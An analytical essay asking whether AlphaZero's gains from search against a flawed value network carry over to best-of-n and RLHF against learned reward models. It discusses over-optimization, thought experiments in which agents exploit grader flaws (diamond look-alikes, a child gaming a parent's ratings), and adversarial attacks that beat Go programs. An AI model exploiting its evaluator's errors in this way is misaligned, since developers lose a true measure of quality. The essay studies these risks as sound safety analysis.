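# Why the robustness of game search may not carry over to learned reward models

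## How search uses a learned evaluator

Many AI systems choose what to do by producing candidates, scoring each one with a neural network, and acting on the one with the best score. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, chooses moves this way in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and developers of language models can choose written answers in much the same way. The scoring network is an evaluator, a learned function that assigns a score to a position or an output. Search means producing and comparing candidates, so more search involves comparing more of them or looking further ahead.

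In Go, more search usually makes a program stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured the effect on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalizes. The program had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most probable, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four, so a lead of more than 2,000 points implies that the program without search would almost never win. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, allowed a network for Go on a 9×9 board between 0 and 800 simulated lines of play per move, and its win rate against a fixed opponent rose as that number increased.

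Results for language models are less consistent. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six current reward models, which are evaluators trained on preferences between answers, to score existing language-model answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. They then drew n answers at random, kept the one with the highest score, and checked whether it was correct. As n grew, the chance that the sample contained at least one correct answer rose quickly, but the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer often rose more slowly, levelled off, or fell.

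The ground truth is the fact or standard the evaluator should track, such as who won the game, whether the proof is valid, or whether the advice was good. In a game, the rules determine the ground truth by assigning a final result of win, loss or draw. Over-optimization is the stage at which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but quality by human standards improves only at first and then often declines. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once people make it a target.

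### One move by AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's neural network, which takes a board position as input and produces two outputs, p and v. A list of probabilities, p has one entry for each legal move and serves as the policy, the part of a system that proposes moves or writes outputs. The number v estimates the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. A value of 0.5 would fit a position from which the player wins three games in four and loses the fourth. The part of the network that learns to produce v is the value network, which serves as the evaluator.

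Before each move, the program runs a tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies and passing the scores it finds back to the first move. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations (800 per move during training), each adding a little to a growing tree of positions. For every move in the tree, the program stores the probability P that the policy gave it, the number of visits N so far, and the average value Q of the positions found after it.

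A simulation starts from the position on the board and repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus. The bonus is large for moves that the policy rates as probable and shrinks as their visits accumulate. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the full expression for MuZero, a successor program that took over much of AlphaZero's search:

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

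Here c sets the weight of the bonus. The simulation continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position and runs the network on it once to get move probabilities and a value. If the simulated game has ended, the program uses the score given by the rules instead. It then goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move on it, and updates each move's average with the new value.

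An invented example shows how the averages guide the search. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.3. After ten simulations, A has eight visits and an average value of 0.10, while B has two visits and an average of 0.30. With c at 1.25, roughly its value in MuZero for small trees, the sum is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, so the next simulation follows B. If the new position beyond B scores −0.60, B's average drops to zero and its sum to 0.31. A's sum is now 0.38, so the simulation after that returns to A.

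When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, to keep the games varied. A move collects visits only if its average evaluation stays high as the tree beneath it grows, so one inflated evaluation is not normally enough to get a move played. Silver and colleagues argue that a deep network may introduce spurious errors into its evaluations, but that averaging over a large tree tends to cancel them. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess programs, assumes the best play for each side at every step and passes a single score up the tree, so the largest errors can pass all the way up to the first move. In their tests, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than the alpha-beta programs Stockfish, in chess, and Elmo, in shogi.

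### From preference pairs to a reward model

Most of what people ask of language models has no counterpart to checkmate. Developers therefore often build an evaluator from human comparisons through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for its model InstructGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators choose the better one. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single right answer.

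One example comes from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, since political offices change hands. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training data includes the prompt, the two answers, and which one the annotator preferred, but not why, whether for its accuracy or its cautious tone.

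The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that produces a single number r for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability is about 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and about 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. This is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers.

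The fit is never perfect, partly because the data are noisy. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent among human annotators. They trained their own reward models on the choices of a larger reward model, which stood in for people, and in some runs they deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. The trained models matched 60 to 75 percent of the choices in held-out data. Such a model ranks many pairs wrongly even before a developer searches against it.

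There are two common ways to use the reward model. The simpler one, best-of-n, draws n outputs from the policy (here, the language model) and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Yano and colleagues tested this procedure. The value of n can be large, and Coste and colleagues used up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

The other way is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers rarely maximize the score alone. As Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may then drift far from the model it started as and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without getting any better. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

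average reward − τ · (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. A high τ keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which limits both how much it can gain from the reward model and how far it can exploit that model's errors.

### Searching at the time of use and learning from past search

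Best-of-n and reinforcement learning maximize the same score, but at different times. Best-of-n searches at the time of use. The system uses computing power to answer one prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning does the computation in advance and stores the result in the weights, so the model can later produce a high-scoring answer on the first attempt without using the reward model.

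AlphaZero searches before every move, and its developers also use search to train the policy. They adjust the policy to match the visit counts from earlier searches, so the next search starts from better proposals. A network can learn a lot this way. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network without any search at 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an older program that did search and that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

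*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of AlphaZero agents in the board game Hex, found that computing power used in training and computing power used during play can partly replace each other, following a simple relationship. The study reports a prior expectation that search during play would need much less computing power than training, because search has to optimize for a single case, while training has to optimize over the whole range of cases that may come up. Search during play does not require search during training. Ota and colleagues trained a 9×9 Go network on games against itself without any tree search, and it still became stronger when they added tree search during play.

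Extra search does not always help, even with an evaluator like AlphaZero's. He et al. cite an earlier finding that, in most domains, using search at test time added little to the performance of MuZero's policy alone. One explanation they mention is that the policy was already optimal, which would leave search nothing to improve. In their own experiments on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout, however, MuZero performed substantially better with search than with its policy alone.

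An evaluator's errors also spread further when it is used during training than when it is used to choose among finished answers. If best-of-n selects an answer that the reward model overrates, only the user who receives that answer is affected, whereas if reinforcement learning rewards such answers, the language model learns to write more of them, even for prompts the reward model has never scored.

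### What the two evaluators learn to predict

Value networks and reward models are both neural networks trained on finite data, and both are wrong on some inputs. In both cases, another process then searches for inputs with high scores. Some of the high scores it finds will be accurate and others will be evaluator errors, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Game evaluators differ in their training targets. AlphaZero's value network learns to minimize the squared difference between its estimate v and the game's final result z. The program plays against itself, which supplies a result for every position. Some other evaluators learn from another evaluator's estimates instead. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the network in Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, learned from the estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish, which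 relied on human chess heuristics. Those estimates still measured which side stood better in a game with fixed rules.

A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers a person will choose. The formula that turns these choices into scores uses the same logistic curve as Elo ratings, with players in place of answers and game results in place of human choices. Because the formula contains only the difference between two scores, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. A reward of 0.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and it reflects the annotators' judgment. A value of 0.5 from AlphaZero, by contrast, is a forecast that can be checked against the result of the game.

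## The argument from AlphaZero, premise by premise

Searching for the highest score tends to pick out plans that the evaluator overrates. Suppose an evaluator is right about 999 plans in every 1,000, but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, a far higher score than any good plan. If a planner (the part of a system that searches for plans) compares three random plans, it has about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a worthless one. If it compares 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent, and it will choose a worthless plan whenever it finds one. More generally, the best-looking of many options is probably worse than it looks, and the gap usually grows with the number of options. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

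AlphaZero looks like a counterexample because it plays better by comparing large numbers of positions, even though the network it uses to evaluate them makes errors. Whether we can expect the same of reward models depends on why the curse does so little damage in games.

### The planner as an adversary

In 2023, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, debated online whether the evaluator inside a powerful system must be adversarially robust, meaning accurate even on inputs chosen to make it fail. Chatbots need some of this robustness because some users try to break them. Some researchers doubted that systems without hostile users need it too. If such a system pursues the goals its developers gave it, there is no obvious attacker, and if it is working to defeat its own safeguards, something has already gone wrong at an earlier stage.

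One answer was that the planner acts as the attacker. Suppose an agent has a value network that scores situations, a policy that proposes actions, and a world model, which is a network that predicts the results of those actions. The agent runs Monte Carlo tree search and takes the action with the best expected outcome. No part of the agent is designed to be hostile, but the search favours whatever the value network scores highest, including strange outcomes that it mistakenly scores far too high. One participant compared this to players of a tabletop role-playing game who discover that the house rules let them make an enormous explosion from bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion. The players only want to win and have nothing against the person running the game, but the epic battle that person had planned never takes place.

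The opposing answer was that a planner is a tool the rest of the agent uses. People plan by building on methods that have worked for them and avoiding methods they expect to mislead them. They do not imagine every possible course of action and take the one that feels best. Few people would pay someone to write the most convincing plan possible and then carry it out because it convinced them. An agent that knows its own judgment is fallible has the same reason to be careful. Another participant pointed out that an agent can rely on what worked before only if it has a dependable way of telling what worked.

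### Real diamonds and cheaper look-alikes

The two sides tested their positions on a thought experiment. Developers train an agent to make diamonds. Its evaluator recognizes diamonds correctly in every training situation, but it would give the same score to an artificial look-alike that nobody made during training. Look-alikes are much easier to make, so the agent could score many times higher by making them than by making real diamonds.

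Those who saw the planner as an adversary expected look-alikes. An agent would not avoid them by refusing to think about anything that might manipulate it, such as a simulation of a hostile intelligence, because the look-alikes are successes by its own standard and so there is no error to avoid. Look-alikes could arise even if they never came up in training, since an agent able to think of opening a print shop to earn money can also think of printing banknotes. People extend their values to new cases too. Someone who cares about saving lives may come to favour copying minds into computers, although every life they have known depended on a body.

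The other side expected the agent to produce real diamonds, because making look-alikes takes different steps and training had rewarded only the steps that led to diamonds. The agent would ask how to get diamonds, consult books and jewellers, and learn methods that produce real ones. It might accept a look-alike if someone handed it one, but it would have no reason to seek one out. On this view, the evaluator's score helped shape the agent's habits but is not the agent's goal.

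The disagreement narrowed when the participants discussed particular designs. Both accepted that an agent which runs Monte Carlo tree search and takes the action with the highest expected value is optimizing its value function, though the defender of the diamond-making agent added that such a design also needs some way of proposing actions. They agreed as well about an agent that picks a possible future h with probability

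P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

and then takes the action that leads to it. Here U(h) is the evaluator's score for that future, the sum covers all possible futures, and T is a temperature that sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose there are 1,000 futures with real diamonds, each scoring 10, and one with look-alikes, scoring 30. At a temperature of 10, the agent picks the look-alikes less than 1 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2, it picks them about 96 percent of the time. An evaluator used in this way has to be accurate about every future, however rare.

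The defender replied that any practical agent scores only a limited number of candidates, drawn from a model of plausible plans, rather than weighing every future. For example, if a network scores how much an image looks like a face, a direct search for the highest-scoring image may well end in meaningless noise. But if someone draws 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keeps the five with the highest scores, all five will probably show faces, because the generator hardly ever produces the noise that would fool the network.

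This reply makes the dispute about how much selection it takes to reach an input that fools the evaluator. Keeping the best of 10,000 candidates is about 13 bits of selection, since halving 10,000 13 times leaves roughly one. That is fairly safe if fooling the evaluator takes 30 bits, but not if it takes 10. The participants had no measurement of this threshold for any real evaluator. Best-of-n has the same structure, since the language model generates candidates and the reward model scores them. Coste and colleagues used 12,500 answers per prompt, which is slightly more than 13 bits.

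Reinforcement learning weakens this protection because it changes the generator. If the evaluator overrates blue diamonds, training over-rewards actions that lead to them, and the policy may later paint diamonds blue if it finds blue paint. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect.

Both sides thought the evaluator should keep learning for as long as the policy does, but they disagreed about how much this would achieve. Suppose the policy finds a flaw in the evaluator every 100 training steps, and human labels correct the flaw within 50. Each correction improves the evaluator, but by then the policy's tendency to try odd tricks has earned some reward, and it may earn more when the policy finds the next flaw. The defender answered that ordinary diamond-making earns reward all the time, so training should strengthen it more than the tendency to try tricks. The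 critic worried mainly about what happens after training, when nobody is labelling the results and a new environment may offer flaws that the old one did not.

### The case against optimizing a grader

An alignment researcher had already argued in 2022 against designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. The argument used a parable about a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Both behave alike while she is cleverer than the child. As the second child grows cleverer, it notices that her judgment also responds to other things. For example, she likes the gym teacher and rates the child a little higher for spending time near him. A clever enough child would stop working and look for whatever produced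 the highest rating.

According to this argument, imperfect values do less harm than an imperfect grader. A person who loves white diamonds and a person who loves pink ones will both make diamonds, despite their different values. An agent that cares about assessments of diamonds may make none, because some plan unrelated to diamonds will get a higher assessment. The researcher was about 90 percent confident that developers would fail to train a grader that could withstand an actor as capable as itself, or even a somewhat less capable one. Adding more graders would still leave one part of the system benefiting from another part's mistakes.

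The objection applied to agents whose main goal is the grade itself, and to any search over all possible plans. It did not apply to using an evaluator to reward an agent during training, or to a person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and chooses the most appealing. The danger also depends on the number of possible plans. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. With only a few possible actions, the problem is mild. The researcher also thought it far harder to manipulate a human judge with a position in a video game than with a situation in the real world, because so much more can happen in the world.

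Other researchers objected that planning is useful and that developers will build systems that plan. Someone has to make those systems safe, and an AI that avoids thorough search may lose out economically to one that does not. The reply was that searching over all plans is wasteful as well as dangerous, since the designer must spend effort defending the evaluator against the system's own search. Restricting the search also has limits, since people consider far fewer ideas than a computer does and still fall for scams and cults. Charitable funders know that applicants tailor proposals to please them, and they respond by examining proposals more carefully rather than giving up on evaluation.

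A deeper objection was that instilling good values also requires good evaluation, so in either design someone has to judge correctly what the agent is doing. If the developers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds during training, they will reward the agent for making pictures, and it may come to value them. A mother who means to reward hard work may end up with a child who values difficulty for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. The evaluator can have some errors, as long as the agent cannot find them. After a long exchange, one defender of instilled values still considered them the more promising approach but agreed that this was not obvious.

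For reward models, the objection about instilled values is the hardest to avoid, because developers use reward models to teach qualities they cannot write down. The appeal to an agent's motives also doesn't help with best-of-n, because a fixed rule outside the language model selects the answer, whatever the model has learned to value. The only protection against the reward model's errors is the language model's tendency to write plausible answers.

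In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at FAR AI rated popular alignment methods by how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit a helper model used to align it. They subjectively judged many methods to be high-risk and none to be risk-free. Training by imitation, which gives the main system no score to maximize, got one of the lower risk ratings. The researchers worried more about flaws in the helper than in the finished system, because a flawed helper can lead developers to train the wrong goals into the main system.

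### The optimistic argument in steps

AlphaZero runs the kind of search that the critics used as their example of an adversarial planner. The argument that its success should reassure people about reward models can be reconstructed in six steps, though no participant in the debates above put it forward in this form.

1. AlphaZero's value network makes errors.
2. AlphaZero's search maximizes over that network's scores.
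3. With more search, AlphaZero plays better.
4. Therefore, maximizing over a flawed evaluator need not exploit its flaws.
5. Reward models are similar enough to value networks.
6. Therefore, maximizing over a flawed reward model need not exploit its flaws either.

Good evidence supports the first premise. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's policy and value network contradict each other in many positions, and that the value network is also inconsistent with itself. Small changes to a position can cause errors that search does not correct. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, researchers added two meaningless stones to positions from AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. In 58 percent of the games, they could make KataGo, a widely used Go program of the same type, choose a losing move even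 with 50 simulations of tree search.

The second premise is only roughly true. AlphaZero's choice of move depends on averages over many positions, on a policy that steers the search away from moves that look poor, and on the rules wherever a simulated game ends. Each of these features reduces the influence of a single inflated score. They also mean that AlphaZero's success is evidence about one kind of search, and says less about best-of-n, which relies on a single score for each answer. (Researchers also dispute whether AlphaZero as a whole is optimizing for reward, but the six steps do not depend on the answer.)

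AlphaZero's results support the third premise, but they describe average play against ordinary opponents. If search helps a program in most positions and hurts it in a few, its rating will still go up. Suppose a Go program is in a lost position that its value network has not recognized as lost. Moves after which the network's evaluation still misses the weakness will score higher than moves that expose it but give the program a better chance of recovering. The program is then exploiting its own evaluator, and it may still win most of its games. A high rating therefore doesn't rule out weaknesses that a targeted attack can find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo more than 97 percent of the time at superhuman settings.

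Step 4 follows if "need not" means only that maximizing over a flawed evaluator sometimes does more good than harm. AlphaZero establishes this, since one clear case is enough, but it does not show how common such cases are or what makes them possible. Nor does an improvement in average play establish the stronger claim that search does not exploit an evaluator's flaws.

### Where the differences between games and open-ended tasks apply

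The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Value networks and reward models have much in common as software, and the type of network does not seem to matter. Language models also play chess, Connect Four and Hex better when they guide a tree search and supply the evaluations themselves. The relevant differences are in the setting and the source of the training data.

Exact rules and final results count against premise 2 as well as premise 5. When a game search reaches a finished position, it uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. In the opening it may reach no finished positions, so every score comes from the network, but the share that comes from the rules grows as the game nears its end. A search over written answers normally has no such results. The reward model scores even the complete answer, and nothing later in the search can correct that score.

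Self-play, in which a program trains on games against copies of itself, affects how much step 4 can support. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, an article from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes a feedback loop in which better networks make the search stronger and a stronger search gives the networks better examples to learn from. Because each copy faces an opponent of its own strength, the games also get harder as the program improves.

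If the value network overrates some type of position, the search will steer towards it, the program will lose some of those games, and the losses will become corrective data, meaning true labels for the positions that search prefers. The network still makes errors at the end of training, as premise 1 says, but training has had many chances to correct the errors that the network's own search could find. AlphaZero's success is therefore evidence about evaluators trained in this loop. Premise 5 is weakest for reward models that developers train once and then freeze, because those models have not been through the loop.

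The closed state space of a game also counts against premise 5. A Go board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white. A player can reach an unusual position, but cannot add a new kind of piece, change how the rules count the score, or write a message to the scorer. An answer in ordinary language can contain flattery, false confidence, invented references or instructions to its reader, and a reward model may respond to any of these. There are far more ways for an answer to mislead than anyone can include in the training data.

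Step 6 inherits these weaknesses. It is false if it means that search against a reward model is always safe, given the over-optimization that Coste and colleagues describe. The weaker claim that such search can be safe under some conditions is plausible, and it would be useful to find out which features of AlphaZero supply those conditions and whether developers can reproduce them.

### Five inferences from AlphaZero's success

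People who appeal to AlphaZero may have any of several conclusions in mind, and the evidence can support one without supporting the others.

1. Search over a flawed evaluator is not self-defeating. This is the weakest of the five and requires only the first four steps. A single system that gains from search in spite of its evaluator's errors is enough to establish it.

2. More search keeps helping. This is a claim about the whole curve, including amounts of search that nobody has tried. Early gains are poor evidence for it, because over-optimization also begins with gains. The experiments that bear on it increase the amount of search a long way and measure true quality separately from the evaluator's score.

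3. Training repairs the errors that search finds. In games, self-play supplies the corrections automatically. For a reward model, people would have to examine the outputs that it overrates, mark them down, retrain it and repeat the process. That works only if they can recognize what is wrong with those outputs, and if repairing one error does not leave the next search with another that is just as easy to find.

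4. A planner need not become its evaluator's adversary. The evaluator may keep serious errors that the planner seldom reaches, because the policy proposes mostly sensible candidates or because the search averages over many scores. The inference could hold for a moderate amount of search and fail for a larger amount, or hold for a fixed policy and fail once reinforcement learning has changed the policy.

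5. The recipe extends to open-ended tasks. The recipe here is the whole combination of a policy, an evaluator, a search and further training on what the search produces. For this inference to hold, an open-ended task needs something that does the work of a game's final result: a source of ground truth that the system cannot influence, available often enough to correct the evaluator while the search goes on.

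## Exact rules and final results as a check on the evaluator

Because a game has exact rules, a search can check the value network's estimate of a move against its estimates of later positions and, if the search reaches the end of the game, against the actual result. A reward model has no such check, which is one reason to doubt premise 5 of the optimistic argument. The more of AlphaZero's success comes from the check, the stronger this reason is.

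### How looking ahead corrects an estimate

Suppose the value network scores the position after move A at 0.8 and the one after move B at 0.6. All scores here are from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B. A program that relied on the network alone would play A. But A loses by force within three further moves. The opponent offers a sacrifice, and whether the player accepts or declines it, the opponent's next move wins the game.

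The network's scores barely reflect this at first. It scores the position after the sacrifice at 0.7, only slightly below the 0.8 it gives after a quiet reply. The score falls to 0.1 if the player accepts the sacrifice and to −0.2 if the player declines it. After B, the opponent's best reply lowers the score to 0.5, where it stays.

Traditional chess programs use a rule called minimax to pass such scores back to earlier positions. A position takes the highest score among the positions that can follow it if the player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move.

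| Moves looked ahead | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | B |

At two moves, the search accounts for the opponent's replies, which lowers both scores but does not yet change the choice. At three moves the choice changes, although the search has not reached the end of any game. The network is the same, but it is now evaluating positions closer to the danger, which are easier to judge. At four moves the search reaches finished games, and the rules give a score of −1 in place of an estimate. From then on, the network's ratings of the positions after the sacrifice make no difference.

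AlphaZero averages scores instead. Suppose its first five visits to A evaluate the positions after A itself, the quiet reply, the sacrifice, the acceptance and the refusal, in that order. These scores average 0.44, already below B's average of 0.55 from scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Two more visits, both reaching finished games, lower A's average to 0.03. The early estimates stay in the average, so A would need 67 such visits in all to fall to −0.9. This usually does no harm, because A only has to fall below B.

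However, averaging can be slow to reflect one strong reply among many harmless ones. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which UCT, the most widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search, tended to misjudge "shallow traps", positions that the opponent can win by a short forced sequence.

### When deeper search makes play worse

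Deeper search does not necessarily help, because minimax can carry an evaluator's largest errors back to the first move. In the 1980s, researchers constructed games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions, an effect they called pathology. Pathology does not often occur in practice, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games.

One experiment suggests that final results are part of the reason. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. The program showed the pathology when the function recognized wins only at the bottom level of the tree, but not when it recognized wins at various levels. The experiment used minimax, so it is only indirect evidence about AlphaZero's averaging, but it shows that where results appear in a tree can decide whether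 searching deeper helps.

Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2010 analysis that found the pathology was worst where each position offers many moves, where neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and where the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. Most real games did not show it, but some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah did.

Nguyen and Ramanujan studied whether averaging is immune to pathology, using artificial games in which they could set how many of the alternatives to the best move turn a win into a loss. They proved that when all of them do, UCT can choose worse moves with more simulations even if its evaluator is perfect. The proof requires a very large exploration bonus, with a weight of about 330 for a search of 100 positions. At that weight the search spreads its visits almost evenly, so its averages include many moves that no competent player would make.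 The theorem is therefore weak evidence about well-tuned programs, although the study's experiments also found pathology in a range of these games.

### A finished answer has no next position

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to one answer and 1.2 to another. The first supports its main claim with a reference that the language model made up, while the second is plainer and correct. Best-of-n sampling returns the first because it has the higher score. Both answers are complete, so there is no later position in which the mistake would be easier to see. With more computing power, a Go program can examine the consequences of its move, but best-of-n only produces more answers for the same reward model to score.

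Developers also use this kind of selection in training. The RLHF Book describes rejection sampling, in which developers filter candidate answers with a trained reward model and fine-tune the language model on the top ones. The language model can therefore learn from answers that the reward model overrates.

A developer could instead search over unfinished answers, adding a sentence at a time and scoring each partial text. This would recover some of the benefit of lookahead, because a weak argument may be easier to recognize once the model has written out its next steps. But no opponent looks for the reply that exposes the flaw, and every branch of the search still ends in a complete answer that an evaluator must score.

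The nearest counterpart to a game's final result is what happens after someone receives the answer. For example, a reader may look up a cited reference and not find it, or follow the advice and have it fail. By then the search is over, and often nobody records the outcome. Tasks such as formal proof are an exception, because a checker can test whether the output is correct during the search.

### Does enough search wash out the network's errors?

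The writer Gwern and the alignment researcher Alex Turner disagreed, in the comments on Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, about how much final results, as opposed to the learned network, explain AlphaZero's behavior. The immediate question was whether AlphaZero optimizes for its reward, which in a board game is the final result.

AlphaZero learns an evaluator from game results and then searches over that evaluator's estimates. Turner thought this did not imply that the whole system directly optimizes the result, and that it might instead pursue something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would have agreed that the system directly optimizes the result if most of the optimization came from searching over the true reward, but held that in AlphaZero it does not.

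Gwern replied that Monte Carlo tree search is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its choice approaches the best one as the search grows. If the tree keeps expanding, it eventually contains the whole game, every line ends in a true result, and the network's mistakes stop affecting the choice. On this view the network is a cache that saves the program from repeating earlier work. Gwern also noted that tree-search programs in Go and chess give up pieces or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind, because only winning counts, regardless of the margin.

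That habit is good evidence that the programs play to win rather than to capture. It doesn't show whether the search or the network is responsible, since a network trained to predict wins would lead to the same behaviour. Gwern also addressed this point, arguing that the network's estimates come from the reward and that the system eventually corrects them.

The claim about unlimited search rests on a 2006 theorem, which shows that the probability of UCT picking a wrong move goes to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. The theorem assumes that the scores fed into the tree are right on average. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) applies this to search with a neural network. It treats each estimate as a true value plus an error, and the guarantee holds if the average error for each move shrinks to zero as visits accumulate. In a finite game with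 exact rules, this eventually happens because the simulations reach finished positions, where the error is zero.

The search must also keep trying every move, even those the policy rates as poor. AlphaZero's bonus ensures this in the long run, since it grows for a neglected move with the square root of the total number of visits. But suppose the policy gives a strong move a probability of 0.001, and the move starts 0.5 behind the favourite in value. With c fixed at 1.25, the search would first try it after roughly 160,000 simulations, whereas AlphaZero ran 800 per move in training.

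UCT can also be slow to converge. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) reports that the error of a suitably modified UCT is known to fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports tests on trees 24 levels deep in which winning required finding two critical moves. With the position of the earlier move fixed, the time UCT needed grew essentially exponentially with the depth of the later one.

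In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analyse a far worse case, in which the program can stop or continue at every step. With 20 steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to zero, but continuing to the very end gives 1. The rewards are exact, but each one the search finds before the end makes continuing look worse. If the policy rates both options equally, AlphaZero's selection rule needs more than 10^70 simulations to find the best line, whereas an exhaustive search would examine only about two million positions. Nobody expects Go positions to be this misleading, but the example shows that a guarantee about unlimited search can be useless at any practical number of simulations.

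Midgame Go is far from the limit. A position on the full board may have 200 legal moves, which makes 8 million sequences of three moves, and 800 simulations can reach at most one in 10,000 of them. The program instead follows a few promising lines much further. For 9×9 Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, Guei and colleagues report average tree depths of about 15 moves with 400 simulations and 30 moves with over 10,000. Games on the full board often last more than 200 moves, so a midgame search of that depth would stop well short of the end, and nearly all of its scores would come from the network.

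At the search budgets used in practice, Turner's description fits the middle of the game better, and Gwern's fits the end. Other work on AlphaZero is consistent with this. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are sufficiently accurate, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee an improvement with few simulations. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts closely follow the solution to an optimization problem that favors high-value moves but penalizes departures from the learned policy. Developers impose a similar penalty when they train a language model against a reward model.

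Search is still important, since five seconds of it added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network. But in the middle of a game, most of the gain must come from comparing the network's own estimates at later positions, as in the third row of the table above, and only a small part from finished games.

Gwern's argument leads to the opposite conclusion for a reward model, because unlimited search over written answers converges on whichever answer the model scores highest, even if that answer is worthless.

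### MuZero, which searches without the rules

If final results seldom enter a midgame search, exact rules may matter mainly in training. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves, and recognize and score finished games. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), provides a test because its search uses a neural network for all three.

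MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A learned model takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, from which the program predicts a policy and a value. The hidden state need not correspond to a board. Training requires only that the predictions made from it, up to five moves ahead, match what happened in real games and what earlier searches recommended. The program is given the legal moves for the actual position but not for the positions it reaches in search. The search also doesn't detect the end of a game, so it can continue past that point, still taking its scores from the network.

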